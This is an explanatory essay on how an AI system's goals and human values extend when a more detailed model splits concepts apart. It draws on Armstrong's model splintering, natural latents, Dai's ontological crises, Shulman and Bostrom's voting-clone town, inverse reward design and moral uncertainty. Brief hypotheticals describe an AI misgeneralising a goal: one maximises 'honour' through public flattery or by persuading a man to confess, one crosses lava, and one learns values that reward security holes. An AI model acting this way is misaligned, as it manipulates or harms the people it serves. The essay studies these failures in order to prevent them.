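Suppose somebody trains a sorting machine on piles in which every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. The old model records only colour, and R counts the red objects. The refined model also records shape. Counting red objects and counting cubes give the same result on every training pile, so both are refactorings of R. The machine then works in a store with 10 red cubes, 3 red eggs and 2 blue cubes, where counting red objects gives 13 and counting cubes gives 12.

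Any mixture of the form α × (red objects) + (1 − α) × (cubes) also agrees with R on every training pile. With α = ½ the store scores 12.5, and with α = −1 (twice the number of cubes minus the number of red objects) it scores 11. More training piles of the same kind would not help to choose between the candidates.

*Model splintering* is Armstrong's name for the breakdown of a concept when a more detailed or wider model separates features that used to go together. A reward function splinters when its natural refactorings conflict, as they do in the store. Splintering is a more exact form of underdetermination, and one example is the two theories of land ownership that gave different answers about an airliner at 10,000 feet. Learning a new feature isn't enough to cause it. If every red object in the store had been a cube and every blue object an egg, as in training, the machine could have detected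 shapes for years without its goal becoming ambiguous.

The result can depend on whether the machine learns about shapes before or after it enters the store. Suppose it enters while it still sees only colours. It counts 13 red objects there, and when it later learns about shapes, it would naturally go on counting red objects. A machine that learned about shapes during training faces an ambiguity in the same store. So a goal can acquire a definite meaning that nobody chose, through steps that each look harmless. Armstrong advises checking every new model directly against the original training situation, and not only against the latest version of the goal.

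Some readers thought Armstrong had conflated two different problems. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, so it relies on colour. It will call a white cat a dog. The classifier has not refined its model, because it still uses the same features and only the pictures have changed. In Sotala's terms, this is a change in the world itself, while refinement is a change in the understanding of it. Armstrong replied that the same remedies may work for both. That is plausible once a machine is already in trouble, but prevention would differ. One would keep the classifier away from unfamiliar pictures or have it detect them, whereas for refinement one would limit how the machine may change its own features.

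### What makes an extension natural?

This account depends on the word "natural". Without it, every refinement would split every goal into many versions, because countless rules with arbitrary exceptions also agree with all the training piles. One such rule is "Count the red objects, except the one now on the top shelf". Armstrong excludes these rules by requiring that a natural refactoring can be defined simply from the new features, but he admits that he hasn't defined "simply" precisely.

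Which rule is simplest depends on how a model describes the world. "The hotter the better" is a short rule in a model that records temperature in degrees, while "the closer to normal the better" is a short rule in one that records distance from the normal temperature. Two machines given the same training and patient data could therefore generalize differently because they record temperature differently.

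A simple extension can also be wrong. One reader imagined that the manager of a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. A machine that extends its goal in the simplest way would sort the display pieces too. The exception makes sense only to someone who knows what the display is for, because nothing about the objects' colours or shapes explains it.

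Recent theoretical work tries to define "natural" more precisely. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines why concepts split, merge and change their names. It treats a division into concepts as natural if the parts don't duplicate each other and add nothing that wasn't already there. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a more exact result about when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's ontology.

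Two agents, Alice and Bob, may make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain the connection between them with completely different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires that, once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. *Redundancy* requires that one can work out the variable from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. One can work it out from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed motion in one chunk reveals practically nothing about the motion in the other.

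If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can be sure that Bob's variable determines it, as long as his variable fully explains the connection between the two parts, X₁ and X₂. Such a variable must contain all the information the parts share, and this includes Alice's variable because it can be recovered from either part alone. No weaker conditions would give Alice the same assurance. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each of them.

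The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The medians nearly always agree, and someone who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

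This result makes de Blanc's temperature example much less worrying. A quantum model that predicts the chunks of gas as well as the classical one did, and explains how they are connected, must determine the temperature, even if it never mentions atoms. A translation of the agent's goal therefore exists, although the theorem doesn't show how to find it. But natural latents do not exist for every pair of observations, and nobody has shown that the things people value are natural latents. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions about X₁ and X₂, so it applies when people understand the same facts in a new way, but not when an invention changes how those facts are related.

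### Death and honour

The ventilator was an invention of that kind. Doctors had long known that the heart and the brain were different organs. In Armstrong's terms, they had refined their model of death, but the concept did not splinter while the two organs failed together. Nearly everyone who died before the ventilator met both criteria for death, a stopped heart and a stopped brain, but a ventilated patient whose brain has been destroyed meets only the second.

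The Harvard committee based its definition of death on the brain, but the concept became ambiguous again for patients whose hypothalamus still works. These patients are dead by the usual tests but not by the wording of the American model statute. Armstrong's formalism shows exactly where each of these disagreements arises, but gives no reason to prefer one answer.

Armstrong imagined an ancient Greek AI that Homer had programmed to increase honour. Over the centuries, people have used the word for reputation, a code of conduct, chastity, a right to go first, greatness of spirit and the willingness to take revenge. Members of an honour culture would have felt that honour was one thing because these qualities usually occurred together. A powerful AI could separate them. It could raise a man's reputation by flattering him in public, or improve his integrity by persuading him to confess to cowardice.

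The equation for refactoring also helps to distinguish reapplying a value from revising it. The value has only been reapplied if R* agrees with R about every situation that the old model covered, even if its new verdicts look strange, but it has been revised if R* contradicts R about any of those situations. By this standard, the end of duelling was a revision for anyone who came to think that an insulted gentleman of 1750 should not have fought, since the old code covered that case. As in the airspace case, however, we can be no more certain of the result than of our description of the old value.

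Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to break down next. Happy people today mostly have friends, reasonable health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are, but a future technology might provide any of these without the others. Some definitions of happiness would clearly be wrong, such as one that counts a statue of a smiling person as happy, but he thinks that beyond such cases people will have to choose which features to keep. The person who trained the sorting machine could resolve the ambiguity by saying that he meant colour. If nobody has yet decided what happiness requires, asking people what they meant will not be enough, and an agent will need another way to proceed.

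### Rescuing a value

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, addresses the opposite danger, that people will give up a value merely because science describes the thing they value in new terms. He asks readers to suppose that humans valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't feel pleasantly warm, so some people might conclude that warmth does not exist and that they have lost something precious.

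Yudkowsky answers that the warmth is still in the water, and people have merely learned what it consists of. His general rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. He presents this as a claim about what people ought to do, not what they always do. He applies the rule to happiness, which some people think neuroscience has explained away, and to moral responsibility, which may seem impossible if every action has earlier causes.

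Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone does not support the rule. A person who has stopped valuing warmth is consistent, and so is a person who values the motion of particles as others valued warmth. Neither would have any reason to become like the other. He therefore appeals to people who are still confused, because he thinks most of them, on reflection, would prefer not to end up caring about nothing. He uses the word "should" to defend keeping words like "should", and accepts that this could be called circular, though he prefers to call it self-consistent.

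The default works when X corresponds neatly to one Y. It works less well if people used "warmth" for both fireplaces and chilli peppers, which turn out to be hot in physically different ways. They might then value both kinds of heat, or decide that they had never cared about one of them. The default alone does not resolve this kind of splintering.

Yudkowsky also considers values that grew out of a factual mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory on its goodness. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they can go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory and connect it to the facts, instead of looking for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity. Similarly, he thinks that someone who held that "good" means "what God commands" and then stopped believing in God would probably do better to return to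 the moral feelings that had made the theory attractive than to search for a substitute for God.

Private property is a harder case. Alice believes that property should change hands only by consent, but starts to worry because everything she owns is made of atoms, and her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public air. Her theory never depended on a false belief about atoms, so she can keep it without worrying about who owns the atoms she breathes. She could also discard it and work out again what her feelings about ownership and reward imply.

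Yudkowsky leaves open how much explicit moral theory to preserve, and gives arguments on both sides. One argument for preserving it is that Alice would hardly feel helped by someone who threw out her considered beliefs without finding an error in them. Many of the best moral ideas are also explicit theories, and some have mistaken origins. He notes that Christian theology was important to the movement against slavery, so an atheist who discarded every belief with a religious history might discard the belief that slavery is wrong. The argument against preserving every explicit moral theory is that most are incoherent or evil, so keeping them all would produce chaos.

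*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers on this subject usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor and warmth examples have this problem, so they show that a goal can survive a change of ontology but are poor evidence that it usually will.

### Do people have ontological crises?

The human example on LessWrong is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. In a 2012 post, Wei Dai doubted that this is a severe case. The believer's old ontology contained gods, the self, other people and inanimate matter, and the new one contains all of these except the gods. The two are far closer to each other than either is to an ontology of particles. One reader objected that the loss is enormous for someone who derived every duty from God's will. Dai replied that hardly anyone reasons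 that way, even if they say they do.

He thought the serious crisis involved selves, other people, and pleasure and pain. People's values seem to concern these things, and everyday thinking treats them as basic parts of the world, but physics has no label that marks a group of particles as a person or shows how much pain it feels. Even selfishness is easy only because each person's picture of the world has an object marked "me". An AI that pictured the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

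Dai thought that people have never translated their values into physics. They keep their everyday concepts and the values that go with them, and consult physics or medicine when they need a better prediction. He found this rather clever, since it lets people use new science without first deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubted that it would work in a future where minds can have many copies or merge into groups with no clear boundary, because the concept of a person would then no longer fit ordinary life.

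Several readers saw no crisis. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Dai answered that people already disagree about when a foetus can feel pain that matters morally, and about the pain of animals. The history of IVF partly supports both sides. Americans came to accept the procedure without a theory of personhood, but they still disagree about whether it is acceptable to destroy a frozen embryo, which the everyday concept of a person was never made to classify.

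Dai also wanted people to take nihilism more seriously. He raised the possibility that, because evolution produced our everyday ontology without foresight, there is no principled way to translate values out of it, and that some people are right to feel that nothing they valued survives. This has some force against Yudkowsky, since the rule about X and Y assumes that there is a Y to find. It has much less force against someone who only wants to extend a value to the next unfamiliar case. Armstrong makes a similar point when he argues for studying the step from one imperfect model to the next rather than waiting for a perfect one.

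### Translating between people and machines

A goal may also need translating when nobody has changed their mind, because a person and a machine can describe the same events in different terms. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a *sound translation* as one that preserves concepts, so that different symbols still refer to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. The paper is about making AI models understandable, not giving them goals. Such a translation also requires knowing which objects the concept covers, which is unclear when a new kind of object appears.

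Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, deal with goals directly. They describe a person's ontology as a function λ that assigns to each course of events ξ a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature ω that the person cares about. A second list, R, records how much the person likes each feature. The value of the whole course of events is

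G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) × R(ω), summed over all features ω.

The machine may use a different and much longer list of features, λ̂. A *linear ontology translation* is a rule Ψ that recovers each human feature as a weighted sum of the machine's features, so that Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every course of events ξ. Lang and Forré prove that if such a rule exists and also reproduces the person's beliefs about the events they observe, the machine's ontology can express the person's values. Whether the machine can learn those values from the person's feedback is a separate question.

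One of their examples shows how learning values from a person's ratings can fail. A person rates four samples of computer code, which may be valid, simple, syntactically wrong or open to attack. One sample has a security hole that the person does not notice. The ratings therefore fit the person's real values and values that reward security holes equally well. Adding a sample in which the person does notice a hole lets the machine learn the right values, even though the person still misjudges the other sample, provided the machine has accurate information about what the person believed about each one.

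The same calculation works for the sorting machine. Let r be the value of a red object and c the value of a cube. If the trainer scores a pile of ten red cubes at 10, the machine learns only that r + c = 1, and more piles of that kind give the same equation. If the trainer also scores the store at 13, the machine gets a second equation, 13r + 12c = 13. The only solution to both is r = 1 and c = 0, which means the trainer cared about colour all along.

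In their theoretical work, Lang and Forré suggest building the machine's side of the translation from large pretrained AI models, because researchers have found that simple linear methods can extract many recognisable human concepts from a language model's internal activity. They call this proposal preliminary and have not tested it. Their framework also treats the person's features as fixed, so it can translate a settled human concept into a machine's terms but does not cover a person whose own concept is splitting. In the store, the second equation exists only because the trainer could look at the red eggs and say what they were worth.

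## How should an agent choose when old values can be extended in several ways?

People, unlike the sorting machine's trainer, often can't say what their values require in a new case, because nobody has decided yet. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several ways to choose, but most of these methods need something that is hard to get in exactly these cases.

### Where familiar cases stop helping

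People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so it makes sense to call someone "strong". But the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, and there may be no good answer to which of the two people is stronger. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

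Alexander imagines a child whose parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and a prisoner in constant pain is not. These examples fit equally well with a concept of happiness based on how people rate their lives and one based on positive emotion. Yet if she later compares a Finn who rates his life highly but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican in the opposite position, she will have an opinion about who is happier. Alexander guesses that her opinion comes from random variation in how she learned the word. Two people could agree on 99.9 percent of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differed slightly.

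*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* claims that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated, because the most meaningful lives are a constant struggle. If so, happiness is a poor example of a concept that works well in ordinary life, but the child's problem is still unsolved.

Alexander is mainly interested in morality, which he compares to the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line a passenger takes between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But with enough power over the world, each could pursue their principle to a result the others would find abominable. The same conflict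 can occur within one person. Someone who has always followed two of these principles together will feel that the result of pursuing either one alone is wrong.

Many new cases are easy. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong gave the example of a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. He contrasted this with extreme changes of ontology, where it is not clear what to do.

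### One person, one vote

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe a change that would raise this problem, the arrival of conscious computer programs whose interests matter morally. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind quickly and exactly, but the principle "one person, one vote" comes from a world in which nobody could be copied.

Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and one of them, Ana, makes 1,500 copies of herself, each with a complete adult mind. If every mind has a vote, Ana and her copies hold 1,501 of the 2,500 votes, or 60 percent. One reason for equal votes is that people who have to live under the laws should have a say in them, and this applies to the copies too, because a bad law can hurt a copy as much as it hurts Ana. But giving every copy a vote also lets Ana buy an election. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate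 themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop contests from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

One change they mention is to make the creator share her vote with her copies. Ana's group then has one vote in 1,000, and each member has less than a thousandth of a vote. This respects a different reason for equal votes, that nobody should be able to buy more political power than their neighbours. It also fits the idea that elections work well because many people judge independently, since exact copies will tend to make the same mistakes. The drawback is that 1,500 minds have almost no say in how the town governs them, which becomes harder to defend as the copies acquire their own jobs, friends and opinions.

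The town could instead give every mind a vote and limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas, or a bond that prospective parents post to cover their offspring's needs. With a quota of ten copies each, Ana's group would have 11 votes out of 1,010 if nobody else made any, and one-thousandth of the total if everybody made ten. This mostly respects both reasons but restricts the freedom to reproduce. The town would also have to set the limit before the copying, because a quota doesn't settle whether the 1,500 copies may vote once they exist.

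*Ideas wanted*, a post on LessWrong, asked readers what should happen to democracy in such a world. One reader thought that giving every copy a vote would lead to severe restrictions on copying, and also pointed out that equal rights make sense among humans because their abilities, needs and desires are so similar. This third reason supports equal votes for exact copies of Ana, but not necessarily for digital minds that differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

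Ord's (2024) mathematical account of generalization, in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, explains why we can't use past elections to choose between these rules. *Interpolation* estimates a function between known points, and *extrapolation* estimates it beyond them in the directions they already span. If all the known points lie on a line in a plane, estimating the function anywhere off that line is neither, and Ord calls it *hyperpolation*.

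Suppose a group has p original people and n minds, and should have V votes. In every election so far, p and n have been equal, so the rules V = n and V = p have given the same answer, just as counting red objects and counting cubes gave the same answer for every training pile. The rules give different answers for Ana's group, where p = 1 and n = 1,501, but more elections in which p and n are equal would not help us choose between them.

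Ord stresses that hyperpolation has infinitely many solutions and no canonical one, though people can often narrow them down by looking for a simple function. For example, the curve √(x² + 1) is a slice through the cone √(x² + y²) at y = 1. The cone is simpler than the slice because it replaces an arbitrary constant with a second variable, so it is a good guess about the function's values off the line y = 1. In Ana's case, the two main candidates are equally simple. Another default Ord mentions is to give a new point the value of the nearest known one. The nearest point to Ana's group on the line p = n is a group of 751 people with one mind each, so her group would get 751 votes, but none of the reasons for equal votes supports that number. Ord's paper is about functions and doesn't discuss human values, but the comparison shows that a formal default can contribute little when nobody has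 consulted those reasons.

### Which case comes first

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson invented a story about islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) retells it with an islander called Edwin, whose language has the word "ave". All the birds on the island fly, and nothing else there does. Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive, so nobody could tell from his past usage whether the word means "bird" or "flying thing".

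If Edwin first sees a plane in the sky, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that some aves are not living things. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he doesn't call it an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. In both cases he thinks he has learned a fact about the world and has used the word in the same sense all along. In another version, from *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, Edwin finds a crashed plane, takes it for a house, and gives up his belief that all houses are made of wood.

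Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking one in present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually blend into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied the name "Grant's zebra" to the whole species.

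He concludes that later usage helps determine what a speaker meant earlier. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would then need a standing belief about aves that allows for events nobody could anticipate. Whichever view of meaning is right, it is worrying that Edwin can't detect the influence of accident on his own judgement.

Armstrong suspects that values have the same weakness. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he says people can extend their values to new situations in sensible ways, but the result may depend on which analogies they think of first and how they heard about the situation. Suppose the first copy the townspeople meet has lived next door for ten years and complains about her taxes. They will probably see her as another neighbour and find it obvious that she should vote. If they first meet 1,500 copies of Ana who appear the day before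 an election, they will probably think of ballot-stuffing. In either case, they could sincerely say they were only applying the old principle.

An agent could check for this problem by working through the same cases in different orders. If the answer changes with the order, the old value did not determine it, and feeling confident about the answer is little evidence for it.

### Asking the people concerned

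The obvious approach is for the agent to ask the people who hold the values. This works when they know the answer and the agent doesn't, as with the sorting machine. It works less well when they are as unsure as the agent, because being asked may lead them to form an opinion they didn't already have.

It is also unclear who in Ana's town should decide the voting rule. Suppose the town holds a referendum on it and everyone supports their own side. If every mind can take part, Ana's group wins by 1,501 to 999, and every mind keeps its vote. If only the original residents can take part, her group loses by 999 to 1. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A group can't decide democratically who belongs to it without first deciding who may vote on the question.

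Shulman and Bostrom note that the people who create digital minds may be able to choose the minds' preferences, including whether they will accept an arrangement that favours someone else. If so, the minds' consent may only reflect what their creator wanted. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering consent in this way is objectionable, and compare it to engineering the dispositions of human children.

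Asking still has an advantage over the more theoretical methods because it leaves the decision with the people who will have to live with it. Asking is more useful if the agent also shows them the rival extensions and the reason for each. The townspeople may have no opinion about copies in general, but they may well know whether they worry more about people buying elections or about excluding minds.

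### Playing safe

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized caution in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the function literally, it may cross the lava because the function doesn't penalize this.

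Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted. A list of weights w records how much each feature, such as grass or lava, is really worth to her, and w̃ is the list she wrote down. The robot assumes that she chose w̃ because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, M:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)]).

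Here ξ is what a robot following w̃ would do in M, φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature that involves, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a function. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each possible set of real weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w).

Since M has no lava, the designer would have written the same function whether she hated lava, loved it or didn't care. So the robot stays as uncertain about the value of lava as it was at the start. It then draws a number of candidates w₁, w₂, … from this distribution and chooses the course of action whose worst score is highest:

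choose the ξ that maximises minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ).

Some of the candidates give lava a large negative weight, so the robot goes around it.

An agent using this method would also avoid a heap of gold that the designer had never thought about, for the same reason that it avoids lava. Such caution makes sense if mistakes are much worse than missed opportunities, but a very cautious agent could refuse nearly every benefit of a new technology. The method also needs a list of features that includes the new one, or some way to detect that something is new. The scores need a common zero point, because adding 100 points to every option under one candidate doesn't change their ranking under that candidate but can change which candidate gives the worst score. One reader of Alexander's post proposed a similar strategy and suggested first adjusting the candidates so that they roughly agree about ordinary situations.

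The invented scores below show how the strategy would work in Ana's town before anyone has made a copy. Each rule gets a score out of 10 for how well it respects two of the reasons for equal votes.

| Rule | Everyone governed should have a say | Nobody should be able to buy power | Worst score | Average at 50–50 | Average at 10–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vote for every mind | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
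| A vote for every original person | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| A vote for every mind, with a limit on copying | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A cautious agent chooses the limit on copying, because its worst score is 8. Another of Alexander's readers recommended this kind of answer in general, arguing that people should stay out of situations their moral code can't handle and steer the world towards ones it can. A quota does that by keeping the number of minds fairly close to the number of original people.

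But an agent can't always avoid unfamiliar situations. If the 1,500 copies turn up at the polling station, an official has to give them ballots or turn them away, and doing nothing also stops them from voting.

### Dividing credence between extensions

Another approach, shown in the last two columns of the table, is to give each extension a probability and choose the option with the best average. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss this approach for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Their opening example is Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria. She may doubt that she has a duty to give the money away but can still take into account the chance that she does.

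The calculation is the same as in Daniel Dewey's value learner, with moral theories in place of utility functions. If each reason for equal votes has a probability of 50 percent, the limit on copying has the highest average, at 8. If the objection to buying power has a probability of 90 percent, a vote for every original person has the highest average, at 9, but the cautious agent would still choose the limit on copying.

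The scores are the weak point. Someone might say that denying 1,500 people a vote is a hundred times worse than letting one person buy an election. Multiplying the first column by 100 raises the average for a vote for every mind to 100, even though that reason has a probability of only 10 percent. The limit on copying then averages 87.2, and a vote for every original person averages 9. The agent therefore needs a way to compare scores across the theories, and neither theory provides one. MacAskill and colleagues consider rescaling the scores so that they have the same variance under each theory, which would cancel the multiplication. That treats the theories fairly in one sense, but it also ignores the possibility that much more is at stake under one theory than under the other.

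Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, found a large-scale version of this effect among theories about the value of creating new people. As the number of lives at stake grows, averaging across theories pushes the agent towards views that add up everyone's welfare, even if the agent thinks those views are probably false.

Dividing credence works better in an example from Shulman and Bostrom. They imagine digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Giving these minds everything would be a disaster for humans. But if the minds get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent, someone who cares only about total welfare loses almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom think this split may also be at least 90 percent as good from an ordinary human perspective as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so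 much richer. The compromise is attractive because people can divide resources and each side loses little by sharing them.

Votes are harder to share in this way, but it can be done. The town could, for example, give each group of copies a number of votes equal to the square root of its size. Ana's group would then have about 39 votes, or 3.7 percent of the total, and she would need nearly a million copies to win an election alone. It is unclear whether anybody would regard this as a fair extension of "one person, one vote" or just as a compromise between two principles.

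### What would better-informed people want?

People who don't know what their values require might know after learning more and thinking longer. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He wanted the AI to act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree and to hold back where they don't.

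This is sensible advice for many ordinary disagreements. Some of Ana's neighbours may object to voting copies only because they think copies feel nothing, and better information could settle that. The proposal also allows for moral growth, unlike a system that fixes the opinions of one generation. But nobody knows how to compute what a person would want after thousands of years of reflection, so an agent could at best estimate it.

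The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a deeper objection in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to idealise a person, and they can lead to different values. A version of someone who reads the moral philosophers first may disagree with one who spends a century among copies of herself before reading anything. Both know more and have thought longer than the original. If the person's values are whatever her idealised self would want, there seems to be no further fact about which of these selves is the right one. She can't ask an idealised self to choose the procedure either, because she would first need a way to decide which self to ask.

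Two versions of Edwin, for example, may know everything about birds and planes and still disagree about the word "ave" because they met the plane in different ways. Ana's case has a more basic obstacle. When the agent combines everybody's wishes, it has to decide whether to count her 1,501 minds once or 1,501 times.

A defender of idealisation can reply that many procedures will agree about a lot, and that an agent could rely on those points of agreement. This would probably rule out some extensions, such as giving Ana's group 751 votes. Where the procedures disagree, Carlsmith thinks people sometimes have to decide for themselves what to value instead of deferring to an imagined better self, though they may still learn from imagining one.

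### Reflective equilibrium

To decide such cases for themselves, philosophers often use a method that John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. They start with judgements they feel sure of about particular cases and look for principles that explain those judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the two fit together. Nelson Goodman had described the same process for rules of logic in the 1950s.

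Shulman and Bostrom reason this way about digital minds. They suggest that two minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. This appears to rule out treating copies worse than other people. They also imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would probably restrict this, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt any welfare system. If such a limit would be acceptable for humans, a similar limit may be acceptable for digital minds.

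Applied to voting, the test counts against a law that gives Ana a full vote and her copies none, since that law discriminates by origin. The test less clearly counts against making Ana and her copies share one vote, because the original Ana loses as much as her copies do. The method therefore eliminates one option and leaves at least two.

It needs some secure judgements to start from, and these are scarce when the case is completely new. It can also lead to more than one result. Jackman calls the consistent set of beliefs that Edwin reaches after he encounters the plane an "equilibrium". He calls an equilibrium *accessible* if it preserves enough of a speaker's firmly held beliefs and no rival preserves significantly more. Both meanings of "ave" are accessible. On Jackman's view, a practice counts as having changed only if it reaches an equilibrium that was not accessible at the start.

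This helps distinguish reapplying a value from revising it. An agent that chooses between two accessible extensions has reapplied the value, though someone else could reasonably have reapplied it differently. An extension that requires people to give up many firm judgements for no compensating gain would be a revision. Critics of reflective equilibrium object more generally that people can make their prejudices consistent too. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this problem, and want anyone who would claim a special privilege for humans to ask first whether it resembles the doctrines of racial supremacy that people once accepted.

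### Checking for status quo bias

People may also prefer one extension simply because it keeps things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed checking for this by asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is the best. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people would not want to lower or to raise by medical means.

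The test does not prove that a change would be good, because change may be costly or risky, or people may have adapted to the present amount. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a *double reversal test*. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a treatment to cancel the effect. The chemical later disappears, so the treatment would now make them more intelligent than before. If they wouldn't want to undo the treatment, their original objection to greater intelligence probably came from status quo bias.

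In Ana's case, the test works better on the speed at which one person can add voters to the electorate than on the number of copies a person can make, because that number is now zero and can't be reduced. Human parents add a few voters in a lifetime, and each child takes about 18 years to reach voting age. Someone who thinks a faster rate would be bad should say whether a slower one would be better and, if not, why the rate set by human biology is the best one.

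One reasonable answer is that eighteen years gives a child time to form their own opinions and gives everyone else time to adjust. But this is an argument for making copies wait before they vote, not for permanently denying them the vote or making them share one. So the test can turn a vague preference for the old arrangement into a reason, and sometimes lead to a new option. A waiting period would stop Ana from using copies to win next week's election, though her group could still win one in 18 years.

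### True values in hindsight

All these methods assume that the old value contains something that an extension could get right or wrong. Armstrong questions how much it contains. When a change separates things that people had valued together, he thinks we call whatever survives our "true values" only in retrospect. Contraception, for example, separated enjoying sex from having children. It now seems natural to say that people kept their true values and dropped an accidental connection, though a survey taken before modern contraception would have had mixed results, and some people still disagree.

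In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman says that people credit past speakers with more definite and continuous meanings than their usage up to that time could support. Edwin is sure that he always meant "flying thing", but he would have been just as sure that he always meant "bird" if usage had settled that way.

Not every extension is acceptable. Armstrong thinks people have some skill at extending their values, though they often fail, and he wants to automate that skill. Past judgements also rule out many extensions, even when several remain. For example, no reading of "one person, one vote" lets the town take the vote away from Ana's neighbours for having made no copies.

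But his view makes success hard to measure. A comment on *Value generalisation 2* expresses the hope of testing, and partly proving, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. In a case like Edwin's, a human could choose either answer and be satisfied, so both would pass. Similarly, whichever rule Ana's town adopted, most residents a century later would probably say that it was what equality had always meant, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the town had chosen well.

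## What must a model of human values contain?

Most ways of extending "one person, one vote" to Ana's copies worked better when the townspeople knew why they had wanted equal votes. An AI system that extends people's values on their behalf also needs information about why they hold those values, so its model of them must contain more than a record of people's choices. Researchers disagree about what else it should contain.

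### What a bare ranking leaves out

A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse. Sotala acknowledged that economists gain a lot by treating it as a black box, since they can model behaviour from choices without asking what produced them. This becomes a problem when circumstances change, because a ranking doesn't show which part of an attitude depended on the old circumstances.

Invented numbers illustrate this for the airspace case. Suppose a landowner has three reasons to control the air above her field, which are room to build, safety and quiet. Each is worth 10 points at ground level and falls steadily to zero, at 200 feet for building, 1,000 feet for safety and 2,000 feet for quiet. A black-box rule learned from disputes about branches and fences assigns her control the same 30 points at every height.

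| Height | Room to build | Safety | Quiet | Total with reasons | Black-box rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 feet | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 80 feet | 6.0 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 24.8 | 30 |
| 1,000 feet | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 feet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

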